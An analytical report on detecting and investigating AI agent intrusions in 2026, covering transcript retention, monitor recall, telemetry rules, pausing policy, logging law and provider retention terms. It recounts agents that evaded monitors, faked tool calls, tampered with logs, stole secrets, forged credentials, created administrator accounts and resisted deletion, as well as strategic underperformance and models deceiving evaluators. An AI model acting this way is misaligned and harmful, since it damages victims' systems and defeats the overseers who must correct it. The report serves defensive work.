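METR's review gives some reason to expect that a determined search will find large violations. METR concluded that agents at the four companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. This conclusion applies to models from early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

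### A search needs transcripts that still exist

Two other incidents in Anthropic's August risk report, both covered in the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, had opposite outcomes because one left transcripts and the other did not.

From May 2025 to April 2026, outside contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers used the models without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the log of what they flagged, so there were no alerts to review. But Anthropic still had the transcripts, and it used one of its models to review about 133 million exchanges. Apart from deliberate tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them. This was a safeguard failure, not an intrusion by an agent, but the same kind of search would work for both. If Anthropic had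 deleted transcripts after 180 days, those from nearly half of the eleven months would have been deleted by the time the classifiers were restored.

In the other incident, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but without logs it cannot confirm this, and a better monitor would not help now.

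Stored transcripts matter most where no monitor runs. According to thezvi, Anthropic excludes some uses other than coding from its offline monitoring but logs most of that traffic. A later search of those logs can still find a violation, but only if it happens before the retention period ends.

Some violations also become visible only when a reviewer compares requests made at different times. Anthropic says attackers have used stolen accounts or access keys to use Claude against the customers they belonged to, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. If it had deleted each request after answering it, it could have detected an attack only from a single request that looked suspicious by itself. This is one of Anthropic's reasons for moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

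### What the reviewers miss

Anthropic's tests give a rough idea of what share of violations a monitor catches, but the results depend heavily on the test. In April, Anthropic reported that its output-only monitor flagged 96% of a set of conversations, selected for how stealthy they were, from a test in which agents pursue a hidden side task. It flagged only 72% of invented single steps in which a model reasoned about a high-stakes action with bad intent. It sometimes missed harmful plans that the model had considered and then rejected.

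The fuller monitor flagged all of the invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but five of the seven real transcripts that staff had picked out for recklessness or a security risk. The real transcripts are the more relevant test, but with only seven of them, the monitor's true recall (the share of such cases it would flag) could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

Violations are harder to find in long transcripts. On one difficult set of test cases, the fuller monitor's recall fell from 87% to 32% when Anthropic placed 200,000 tokens of harmless transcript both before and after each case. Anthropic considers this arrangement less like its real system, which runs the monitor many times over the course of one transcript. The result suggests that a firm should review a long run in sections instead of giving a monitor the whole transcript once at the end.

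Anthropic's new offline monitors missed the PyPI incident for a different reason. They caught the other incidents they were tested on, but here they accepted Claude Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in their report of 30 July, which said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed.

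In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool call results from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the run. A second reviewer that gets the results but not the agent's reasoning might therefore catch what the first one misses. The reviewer's instructions probably matter too. The large scan did find the PyPI incident, and it started from signs of internet access, which are present whatever the model believes about them.

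The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping, because it is often the clearest evidence of a violation. OpenAI's models wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the evaluator, and METR found that the most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard tasks. However, a monitor should not treat the reasoning as proof that the agent's actions were harmless.

Transcript review is weakest when an agent does less than it could. In its April report, Anthropic estimated that its monitors catch most kinds of misbehaviour by a coding agent, but it made an exception for strategic underperformance. For example, an agent might complete 20% of its tasks when it tries, but secretly hold back on one kind of work and complete only 10% of those tasks.

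Such a gap is almost impossible to see in one transcript, because honest attempts at hard tasks also fail most of the time, so a reviewer has to compare many runs. The reviewer would need about 200 graded tasks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the results are independent. The firm also needs matched tasks, which everyday work rarely provides.

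Finally, a review depends on an accurate transcript, and accounts conflict on how accurate the transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion were. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, agents learned to fake their tool calls, so the commands and results in the transcripts no longer matched what they had done. OpenAI confirms that its models tried to tamper with their message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different copies of the record. An investigator could check a disputed transcript against network and host logs, if the agent could not alter those too.

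## Which signals outside the transcript reveal an intrusion, and how does an alert become a stop?

The clearest signals outside the transcript are actions that an agent's job almost never requires, such as creating an administrator account or logging in with a decoy credential. Most other signals, such as a refused request or an unfamiliar web address, are weak evidence until a person or system connects them. Hugging Face's systems apparently connected such signals in July 2026, but rated the result too low to page anyone. An alert stops an agent only if it reaches a person or program with the authority and tools to act.

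### Signals in account, network and host logs

Intrusions are easier to spot on machines that normally do a narrow range of work. A worker machine that converts datasets repeats a few operations, so a request for a new login token stands out. Intrusions are harder to spot among a coding agent's actions, because the agent routinely installs software, reads configuration files and contacts many websites, and an intruder does much the same.

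An intruder who finds a cloud credential often starts by looking up which account it belongs to and what that account may do. A program that has used the same account for months seldom needs to look this up, though some ordinary tools do so whenever they start. Elastic, which matched its detection rules to the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion, therefore has a rule that flags the first such lookup rather than every one. Other rules flag an account that reads many stored secrets in quick succession. The security firm Rapid7 recommends looking for dataset-processing jobs that unexpectedly read environment variables, which often contain passwords.

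The agents at Hugging Face also left a rarer trace. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that they sent every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which tests whether the cloud would permit an action without carrying it out. Engineers use dry runs when they change infrastructure, but converting datasets, which was the machine's job, does not require them.

Detecting a port sweep is easier than judging whether it was authorised. An ordinary coding agent connects to a few known services, although it may try several ports when a server doesn't answer. An agent in a hacking exercise scans its target as part of the task, which may be why OpenAI's responders let the evaluation continue after the sweep of 27 June. A rule that permits scans of the practice target and flags all others would separate authorised scans from unauthorised ones.

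Outbound connections are a weak signal for coding agents but a strong one for machines with a fixed list of destinations. On 8 July, agents used OpenAI's package server to reach a public bug tracker. Checking that connection against a list of approved destinations would have exposed it, but checking against a list of known malicious sites would not. The agents also ran their control channel through paste sites, public datasets and similar services, all of which have good reputations, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* points out.

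At Hugging Face, even the destination of the requests looked normal, because compromised workers fetched their commands from a public dataset on the company's own platform, and handling datasets was their job. The timing was more unusual, since the control script, according to OpenAI, fetched its command file every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day on each machine. Health checks can be just as regular, so a useful rule would check both the timing of the requests and which process makes them.

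Few tasks require an agent to create an administrator account, so an alert on every new one would raise few false alarms. Agents created two on OpenAI's package server at 20:28 and 20:37 UTC on 26 June, almost nine days before responders found an unauthorised account there. On 20 July, responders had 22 such accounts to remove. The main exception is agents that set up servers, and a firm can check the accounts they create against a list of approved requests.

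A decoy credential, or tripwire, is a password or key that protects nothing and that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to log in with it is suspicious. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research systems, and its July agents would probably have set some off. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. On 19 July, others read 956 stored secrets. Backup programs and security scanners also read secrets in bulk, so the alert should fire when a decoy is used, not when it is read. An agent can still avoid decoys by forging credentials, as OpenAI's agents did after stealing a signing key.

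Elastic advises firms against exempting approved agents from detection rules altogether, even though these agents set off many of the weaker ones. It suggests silencing routine noise, such as repeated package installations on machines that build software, but keeping alerts for credential collection and unusual destinations whichever program is responsible. Approved agents need these alerts too, because a planted instruction can hijack them.

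### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real attacks from daily noise in its security telemetry. According to its 16 July disclosure, correlating several signals exposed the intrusion.

A made-up example shows why correlation helps. A firm has 1,000 worker machines and watches for three weak signals: an unusual secret read, an unfamiliar destination and a refused request to the cloud. Each signal appears on a healthy machine one day in a hundred and has an 80% chance of appearing in a real intrusion.

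| Rule | False alarms across the firm | Intrusions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on any one signal | About 30 a day | 99% |
| Alert on any two on the same machine and day | One every 3 to 4 days | 90% |
| Alert only on all three | One every 1,000 days | 51% |

Requiring two signals is the best compromise here, but the figures depend on the signals being independent. A software update that triggers all three signals on every machine would produce 1,000 false alarms in one day. Language models may help in such cases because they can take into account that an update was under way, whereas someone writing a fixed rule would have to anticipate it.

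Hugging Face had to do this sorting while the agents kept working. Its staff had to correlate thousands of faint signals across several systems, with the successful steps mixed in with failed ones, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Hatagale counts only 56 actions that carried data out, about 0.3% of the total. By noze's figures, the agents took 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, before any data had left a Hugging Face production machine, and 7,677 on Saturday 11 July alone. Hugging Face recovered these actions from the agents' own logs afterwards, so its telemetry would have shown only some of them at the time.

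Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Hatagale and ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) summarise the detection failure in the same way, saying that the security system combined the signals into a coherent finding but did not raise its criticality or page the on-call team. According to noze's summary, however, the signals were never combined during the attack. The disclosure of 16 July fits the first account better, because it credits correlation of signals with the discovery and lists among the fixes that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

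Neither Hatagale nor ZenML gives the time of the first combined finding, but the timeline of the attack shows how much time responders could have gained if they had been paged promptly. Agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face worker at 16:07 UTC on the Saturday. At 19:53, according to noze, they created a privileged container, which has access to the whole host machine. Elastic has a rule for that action. The agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on Monday. If the creation of the container had triggered a page, responders would have had about 29 hours to prevent the download.

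The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access, so Hugging Face must have recognised the intrusion within 58 hours of the first data extraction. That is near the short end of the two to five days that its first disclosure implied. According to ZenML, Hugging Face has since added critical-severity alerts for suspicious behaviour patterns and a tool that flags login tokens used from unexpected places.

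Other firms can use the incident to test their own rules. Hatagale suggests replaying the recorded actions and noting which action first triggers each rule. A rule first triggered by action 5,000 would have raised an alert on 11 July, and one first triggered by action 13,000 would have done so on 12 July. Firms should also run each rule on an ordinary day's work, since a rule that flags everything would score best on the replay. The public replay leaves out live credentials, hostnames and some other details, so it can't test rules that depend on them.

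### Reading the evidence with AI

Hugging Face had AI agents reconstruct the attack from its log, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. It first tried commercial models hosted by other companies, which Hatagale names as Claude Opus and Fable. These models refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

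The company switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. The company advises other firms to choose and test such a model before an incident. The advice is sound, because a refusal during an attack delays containment. A firm that relies on a hosted model could at least test in advance whether it refuses old attack logs.

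The analysis also depended on the full content of the records. The agents had split, scrambled and compressed much of the stolen data, and a plain text search of the logs found only about a quarter of the exposed secrets. GLM-5.2 worked out the encoding and found the key, which the agents had left in their own logs. A log of only times, addresses and file sizes would have shown that data had moved, but not which credentials Hugging Face had to replace.

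### Linking telemetry to transcripts

Hugging Face had to match the agents' logs to its own after the attack. A company that runs agents can prepare the match in advance, because it controls both the harness and the accounts. A typical design has five parts:

1. **A separate identity for each agent run.** Each run gets its own short-lived credential. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package server, so the account name in the server's log could not show which run had made a request.
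2. **A shared trace number.** The harness assigns the run a random number and passes it to the programs and web requests that the run starts.
3. **Hooks.** Around each tool call, a small program like Elastic's logging script records the tool, the time and the trace number.
4. **Streaming to a central store.** The events leave the machine immediately, and the agent has no permission to alter the central copy.
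5. **Correlation rules.** These compare the agent's requested actions with what the telemetry recorded.

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix the layout of a sales report. At 12:00 the agent runs a script, and the hook records the command. At 12:01 the cloud's audit log records a read of the customer database made with the same run's credential. A correlation rule raises an alert because the task did not include that database, and the alert links to the relevant page of the transcript. An analyst can see within minutes whether the script came from the agent, the user or a web page.

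Cloud audit logs often omit the trace number but do record the credential, so an agent's actions can still be traced there through its separate identity. This fails if the agent uses a stolen credential. The remaining clue is then that a valid account is acting from a machine where it has never acted before, which Hugging Face's new token check is designed to detect.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs, measurements and traces, defines common names for these events. Its conventions for generative AI cover creating an agent, invoking it and running a tool, with fields that identify the agent, the conversation and the tool call. At the end of 2025, the project still classed these conventions as in development, so a new version could rename a field and silently break a rule that relied on it. Prompts and tool results are optional fields that a team has to switch on.

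A rule can also miss an action if its log entry arrives late. Entries in Amazon's audit log take five minutes on average to arrive. Suppose a rule runs every five minutes and searches the previous five minutes of activity. If the entry for an action at 12:01 arrives at 12:07, the 12:05 run is too early to find it, and the 12:10 run searches only activity after 12:05. If the rule instead searches the previous half-hour on each run and discards duplicates, it catches the action at 12:10. The firm pays for more searching, but the delay stays under ten minutes.

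### From an alert to a pause

OpenNMS (2026), which makes network-monitoring software, describes how staff can miss an alert after a tool has raised it. The alert may go to a console that nobody watches, an email folder with thousands of unread messages, or a channel that staff muted during the last flood of alarms. Severity levels are meant to prevent this. A single refused connection can wait until morning, but a new administrator account or the use of a decoy should wake someone.

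OpenAI is writing such levels for its agents. Behaviour that will require escalation includes attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between separate runs and breaking through another company's security controls. The most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors already page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

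Under the new rule, responders no longer have to judge correctly how serious an unfamiliar behaviour is. They would have had to pause the evaluation after the port sweep of 27 June, because the sweep was real and not a false positive.

The rule would also have helped on 19 July, although OpenAI describes it for chain-of-thought alerts and that day's alert came from a security tool, at 12:03 UTC. Even if notifying staff and investigating had each taken 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 13:03. Agents stole the credentials for reading the 956 secrets at about 14:43, took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37.

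Firms need a tool to carry out a pause. OpenAI is building one that finds and halts evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. During the July shutdown, responders blocked new runs of the evaluation by the 20th and reported all work with the model family shut down by the 23rd, but on the 29th they found another version from that family still in use. A halt command can reach only what is in the company's inventory, so a firm should test the command on harmless runs before needing it.

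Stopping the agents does not remove what they built or stole. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the package server's cache, and used it to forge a new administrator credential. At Hugging Face, the agents had built a fleet across eleven machines that restarted itself when someone deleted part of it. Containment therefore also requires revoking credentials and rebuilding machines.

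The order of these steps affects which evidence survives, because some logs exist only inside a sandbox. Responders can preserve those logs by cutting the network connection, then copying the disk and memory, and only then deleting the machine. OpenAI preserved the package server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July.

### The cost of stopping on doubt

Let p be the probability that an alert is real, D the damage a real intrusion would do during the time needed to investigate, and C the cost of a needless pause of the same length. On average, pausing is cheaper when pD exceeds (1 − p)C, or

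p > C ÷ (C + D).

If an hour's pause wastes $2,000 of computing and an hour of a real intrusion costs $500,000, the threshold is 0.4%, so the firm should pause even if only one alert in 250 is real. If the agents handle customer orders, so that a pause costs $50,000, and their permissions limit the damage to $100,000, the threshold is 33%. A strict pausing rule is therefore easiest to adopt in evaluations and training, where no customer depends on the next hour of work.

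The working time lost to false alarms depends heavily on how many agents each alarm pauses. The fleet of 1,000 agents has a false alarm every 100 minutes, or about 14 a day. If each one pauses only the flagged agent for half an hour, the fleet loses 0.03% of its working time. If each one pauses all 1,000 agents, the fleet loses 30%, and no company would keep that rule for long.

Pausing only the flagged agent is less effective when agents cooperate. Stopping one of OpenAI's agents in July would have left the others with everything it had posted on the message board. A sensible compromise is to pause the flagged agent on any serious alert, and the whole evaluation when the telemetry shows shared credentials or messages between runs. This requires the separate identities described above, because responders cannot easily tell which agent to pause when several share an account.

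Even when an alert is probably real, responders sometimes watch a human intruder for a while to find every foothold, because acting early can warn the intruder and leave some footholds in place. The company running the agents has less reason to wait, because it has their transcripts and can look for footholds after pausing them. A victim doesn't have those transcripts. Hugging Face's attackers also had several interchangeable control channels, so closing one would not have cut them off. But each hour of watching would have let the agents take well over a hundred more actions.

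OpenAI is also working on infrastructure that ends an evaluation if the paged staff do not respond within a short time. Automatic stops are riskier for agents in ordinary business use, because an abrupt stop can leave a payment or database change half finished, and an outsider who learns what triggers the stop could use it to shut the service down. For those agents, a safer automatic response is to withdraw permission to start new changes or contact new destinations, let the current transaction finish, and keep paging until someone answers.

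## What do laws, standards and contracts require to be kept or deleted?

The main log-keeping rules in force in December 2026 cover the systems that AI agents work on, such as government networks, card-payment systems and stockbrokers' records, but do not mention the agents themselves. They require retention for one to six years. The EU's AI Act will directly require some agents' logs to be kept for at least six months, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. Privacy law and confidentiality contracts limit how long a firm may keep logs, and under some contracts the AI model's supplier stores no transcripts.

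### Minimum periods

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must keep these logs for at least six months (Article 19), and so must the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (Article 26(6)). Each has to keep only the logs under its own control. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so some systems will need longer than six months. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, so a regulator may be able to read how a company designed an agent long after the agent's logs have been deleted.

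These log rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, as the law firm COBALT reports. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that have their own EU safety rules. The European Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready. The Council and the European Parliament chose fixed dates instead, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

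Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that ranks job applicants generally counts, while one that writes software usually does not. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the Act's text, shows that the amendments kept this exemption. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended use, which hardly describes an accidental escape from a simulated network. The six-month rule would therefore have covered few of the agents behind the 2026 intrusions.

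Six months would also have been slightly too short for the slowest of those cases. Anthropic found the January incident in August, but under a policy of exactly six months it would have deleted its last January transcripts by 31 July.

The best-known retention period in the United States comes from Memorandum M-21-31 of 2021, which, according to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*, required federal agencies to keep logs for 30 months, 12 of them in active storage and 18 in cold storage. The White House budget office rescinded the memorandum on 22 May 2026. The office's director, Vought (2026), wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* that keeping vast quantities of logs without clear utility had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

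The new memorandum, M-26-14, requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts and detection tools can use searchable logs immediately, but someone may first have to prepare retrievable logs, for instance by moving them out of cold storage. However, the memorandum also sets out a scale of logging maturity, and agencies must reach Level 3 within 320 days of the publication of a technical guide. Level 3 requires only three months of searchable logs. The six-month requirement appears only at Level 4, which has no deadline. An agency could therefore meet its deadline while keeping logs searchable for half the period that the memorandum calls a minimum.

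Agencies may also have to keep some logs for longer than a year, because the memorandum does not override other records rules. PUPUWEB reports that the US National Archives set a 30-month retention period for security event logs. Unless the Archives has since shortened it, agencies still have to keep those logs for as long as M-21-31 required, though they don't have to keep them in fast storage.

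Two other rules apply to private firms. Organisations that handle card data must follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, under their contracts with banks and card companies. Requirement 10.5.1 tells them to keep audit logs for 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available for analysis. Under the standard's guidance, logs that a firm can restore quickly from a backup count as available. The US securities regulator's SEC Rule 17a-4 requires stockbrokers to keep some records for six years and others, including business communications, for three. They must keep both kinds of record in an easily accessible place for the first two years.

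| Rule | Who must comply | Total retention | Fast-access part | Status | Does it cover agents as such? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | At least 6 months | None set | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, if the use is high-risk |
| M-26-14 | US federal agencies, except for national security systems | 12 months | 6 months | In force since 22 May 2026 | No, only the systems they touch |
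| M-21-31 | US federal agencies | 30 months | 12 months | Rescinded on 22 May 2026 | No |
| PCI DSS 10.5.1 | Organisations that handle card data | 12 months | Latest 3 months | In force | No, only the systems they touch |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US stockbrokers | 3 or 6 years | First 2 years | In force | No, but it covers some of what they write |

The rules for existing systems tend to preserve records of what an agent did, but not of why it did it. If an agent changes a setting on a payment server, the firm must keep the entry in the server's audit log for a year. It can delete the agent's transcript much sooner, unless it treats transcripts as audit logs too. A message that a broker's agent sends to a client is probably a business communication, as it would be if an employee had typed it, but it is less clear whether the chain of thought behind the message is one. M-26-14 lists what logs must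 help an agency establish, including which identity performed an operation and which privileges changed. An agency could probably meet these requirements without keeping any transcripts.

### Standards and guidance written for AI

Two standards on AI logging are nearly finished, but neither seems likely to settle how long to keep agent logs. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems. A company that follows its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, can expect regulators to presume that it complies with the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 was open for comment. The timetable in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, about six months before the first high-risk rules apply.

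CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) sorts the events that a system should log into three groups: those from ordinary operation (such as software errors, possible attacks and user requests), those from automated monitoring, and those from human oversight. It does not list tool calls separately, although a company could log one as the outcome of a user's request. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This is a reason to record widely at first and to keep early records until it is clear which of them matter.

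The draft standard advises companies to keep long term only the logs they need for legal or regulatory purposes, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by VDE, the German electrical engineering association. The summary gives no number of months. The AI Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, but the draft doesn't help companies decide what is appropriate, because it refers them back to the law.

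The US standards body, NIST, also leaves the choice to each organisation. SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, has a blank where the organisation fills in how long it keeps audit records. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of AI agents. The centre sought public comment on how agents can log their actions and intent so that nobody can secretly alter the logs, and how to tie each action to the person who authorised it. The paper proposes no retention period.

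The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, commits developers of the most capable models to keeping what they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. This applies only after a company has recognised the incident, so it does not require anyone to keep the ordinary transcripts in which a later search might find one.

### Reporting deadlines

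Reporting laws affect how quickly a company must be able to read its logs, though they set no retention period. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The table adds two European deadlines.

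| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred | New York State |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident | California's emergency services office, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | The EU's AI Office |
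| GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | 72 hours | The organisation becomes aware of a breach of personal data | The data-protection authority |

All four reporting periods start when the company learns of an incident, not when the agent acts. If a 15-day rule had covered Anthropic's January incident, the report would have been due 15 days after Anthropic found it in August. These deadlines therefore shorten the time between discovery and notice but don't speed up detection. They may even slow it slightly, because the reporting period never starts for a company that never searches its transcripts. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 reduced this problem by also starting the period once a developer had learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Under wording like that, tracing a port sweep to the company's own agents could arguably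 be enough to start the period.

Many agent intrusions would not be reportable under the two state laws. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York amended its law to follow California's closely. Stealing a few hundred rows of a company's database, as Claude did in one incident, would probably not qualify. The reports also go to the state rather than to the victim, so the organisations that had noticed nothing would not have been alerted under either law.

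For incidents that do qualify, 72 hours can be short. Suppose a developer determines at 6 p.m. on a Friday that its agent caused a reportable incident, and the relevant transcripts take 48 hours to restore from archival storage. If staff request the files immediately, they arrive on Sunday evening, leaving 24 hours for analysis. If staff wait until 9 a.m. on Monday, the files arrive about a day and a half after the deadline. The same delay would matter little under the 15-day rule.

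The first report can be brief. California requires the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies and a short description. The GDPR requires the approximate number of people and records affected, and lets an organisation send the details in stages. A company therefore needs quick access to the records that show what happened, when, and on roughly what scale. It can reconstruct the full incident later from archived records.

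M-26-14 requires agencies to hand over logs after a suspected compromise if the FBI or CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, asks for them. Agencies must meet the investigators' deadline as far as practicable.

### Privacy law and confidentiality

The GDPR's storage limitation principle allows an organisation to keep data that identifies people for "no longer than is necessary" for its purpose, and its data minimisation principle allows the organisation to collect only what that purpose requires. Neither principle specifies a number of days. The organisation must state why it keeps a log and be able to defend the period. Detecting and investigating intrusions is a recognised purpose.

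Keeping transcripts is harder to justify than keeping network logs because transcripts contain much more. If an agent answers a customer's complaint about a medical device, the harness copies the complaint into the transcript, along with any customer records the agent opened. A network log of the same work shows only which machines exchanged data. If the customer later asks the firm to erase their data, the firm has to search its transcripts as well as its customer database, unless an exception applies, such as a legal duty to keep the record.

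In 2021 the French data-protection authority, CNIL, recommended that organisations keep ordinary security logs for six months to a year, and accepted longer periods where the organisation can justify them. The AI Act's minimum is six months, so a European firm can usually satisfy both. Where they conflict, data-protection law prevails, because Osborne Clarke's text of Article 19 of the Act makes the minimum subject to other EU and national law, "in particular" on personal data.

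A firm that wants to keep some evidence for longer can, for example, delete the full transcript after a year but keep the list of tool calls, with customer names replaced by codes, for another year. The list would still show that an agent had read 4,000 customer files on a certain night, but it might no longer show whether a planted instruction had caused this.

Contracts can be stricter than the GDPR. A law firm may have promised clients that no outsider will store their documents, and a bank may have to name every company that holds its customers' data. The companies that Anthropic consulted for *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* said that if another company starts holding such data, they have to notify all their customers and update contracts. Some also restrict who may read certain material, including privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. An outside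 reviewer who opens a flagged transcript could break those rules even if the transcript is harmless.

A court can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. The order did not cover customers with zero-data-retention terms, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

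### What model providers keep

Most companies rent the model behind their agents from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The harness sends the instructions, earlier tool calls and results with each request for the model's next step, so the provider receives most of the transcript. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store this content after answering the request. The customer can still keep its own copy.

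| Content | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests from a customer's own software | Deletes within 30 days | Keeps up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse |
| The same, with zero data retention | Does not store after answering | Leaves out of those logs |
| Requests to the most capable models | Keeps 30 days, with a temporary exception for some customers | Can still offer zero retention, with added automated monitoring |
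| Sessions of agents that the provider hosts | Keeps until the customer deletes them | Keeps until the customer deletes them |
| Content that safety systems flag | Keeps up to 2 years | May keep beyond 30 days where reasonably necessary to prevent harm |

Anthropic's pages differ on the first row. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says Anthropic deletes data within 30 days. The more recent *API and data retention* says Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Customers should therefore not count on Anthropic having a copy even on day 2.

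Hosted agents are the main gap in zero retention. Both providers exclude them because a hosted session needs stored data to continue, although Anthropic makes an exception for versions that customers host themselves. Anthropic also does not block customers with zero-retention terms from using features that those terms do not cover, so a developer who switches one on may leave client documents on Anthropic's servers without realising it. However, stored sessions help investigations, because investigators can still use any that nobody has deleted.

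The terms for the most capable models changed three times in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for what it calls Covered Models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, one reason is that an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work, and a monitor can recognise this only by comparing requests. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, and the company records every access in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

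Customers objected to the policy. Anthropic had predicted in its risk report that the policy would be "unpopular" and that it could lose business if competitors did not follow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it announced a system that looks for patterns across related requests while zero-retention content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content behind it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) noted that OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers.

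Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers who join must still store the data for Anthropic's monitors to read. The Stack reports that they keep it in their own cloud accounts, under their own retention policies. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as backing away after pushback from customers, which is true only of storage by Anthropic. The rollout was due to begin in the autumn. Until it is complete, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. By November the 30-day rule also covered versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models.

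### The case for keeping and the case for deleting

The strongest reason to keep transcripts is that nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. For example, the runs behind Anthropic's first three incidents raised no alert. Among the 2026 cases with usable dates, keeping transcripts for 30 days would have been long enough only for AISI's, and for OpenAI's if counted from 8 July. Providers have another reason to keep them, because some attacks are visible only to providers. If a thief uses a company's stolen access key, the company has no transcript, and under zero retention the only copy is in the thief's harness.

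The strongest reason to delete logs is that it protects people even if every other safeguard fails. Stored transcripts can contain passwords, medical details and trade secrets, and an intruder who reaches the store gets all of them. The store would be an obvious target for an agent like those that read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI. A company's promise that staff will not read the data protects people only if the company keeps it, nobody breaches its security and no court later overrides it. Customers also have no practical way to check that a provider used their data only for safety.

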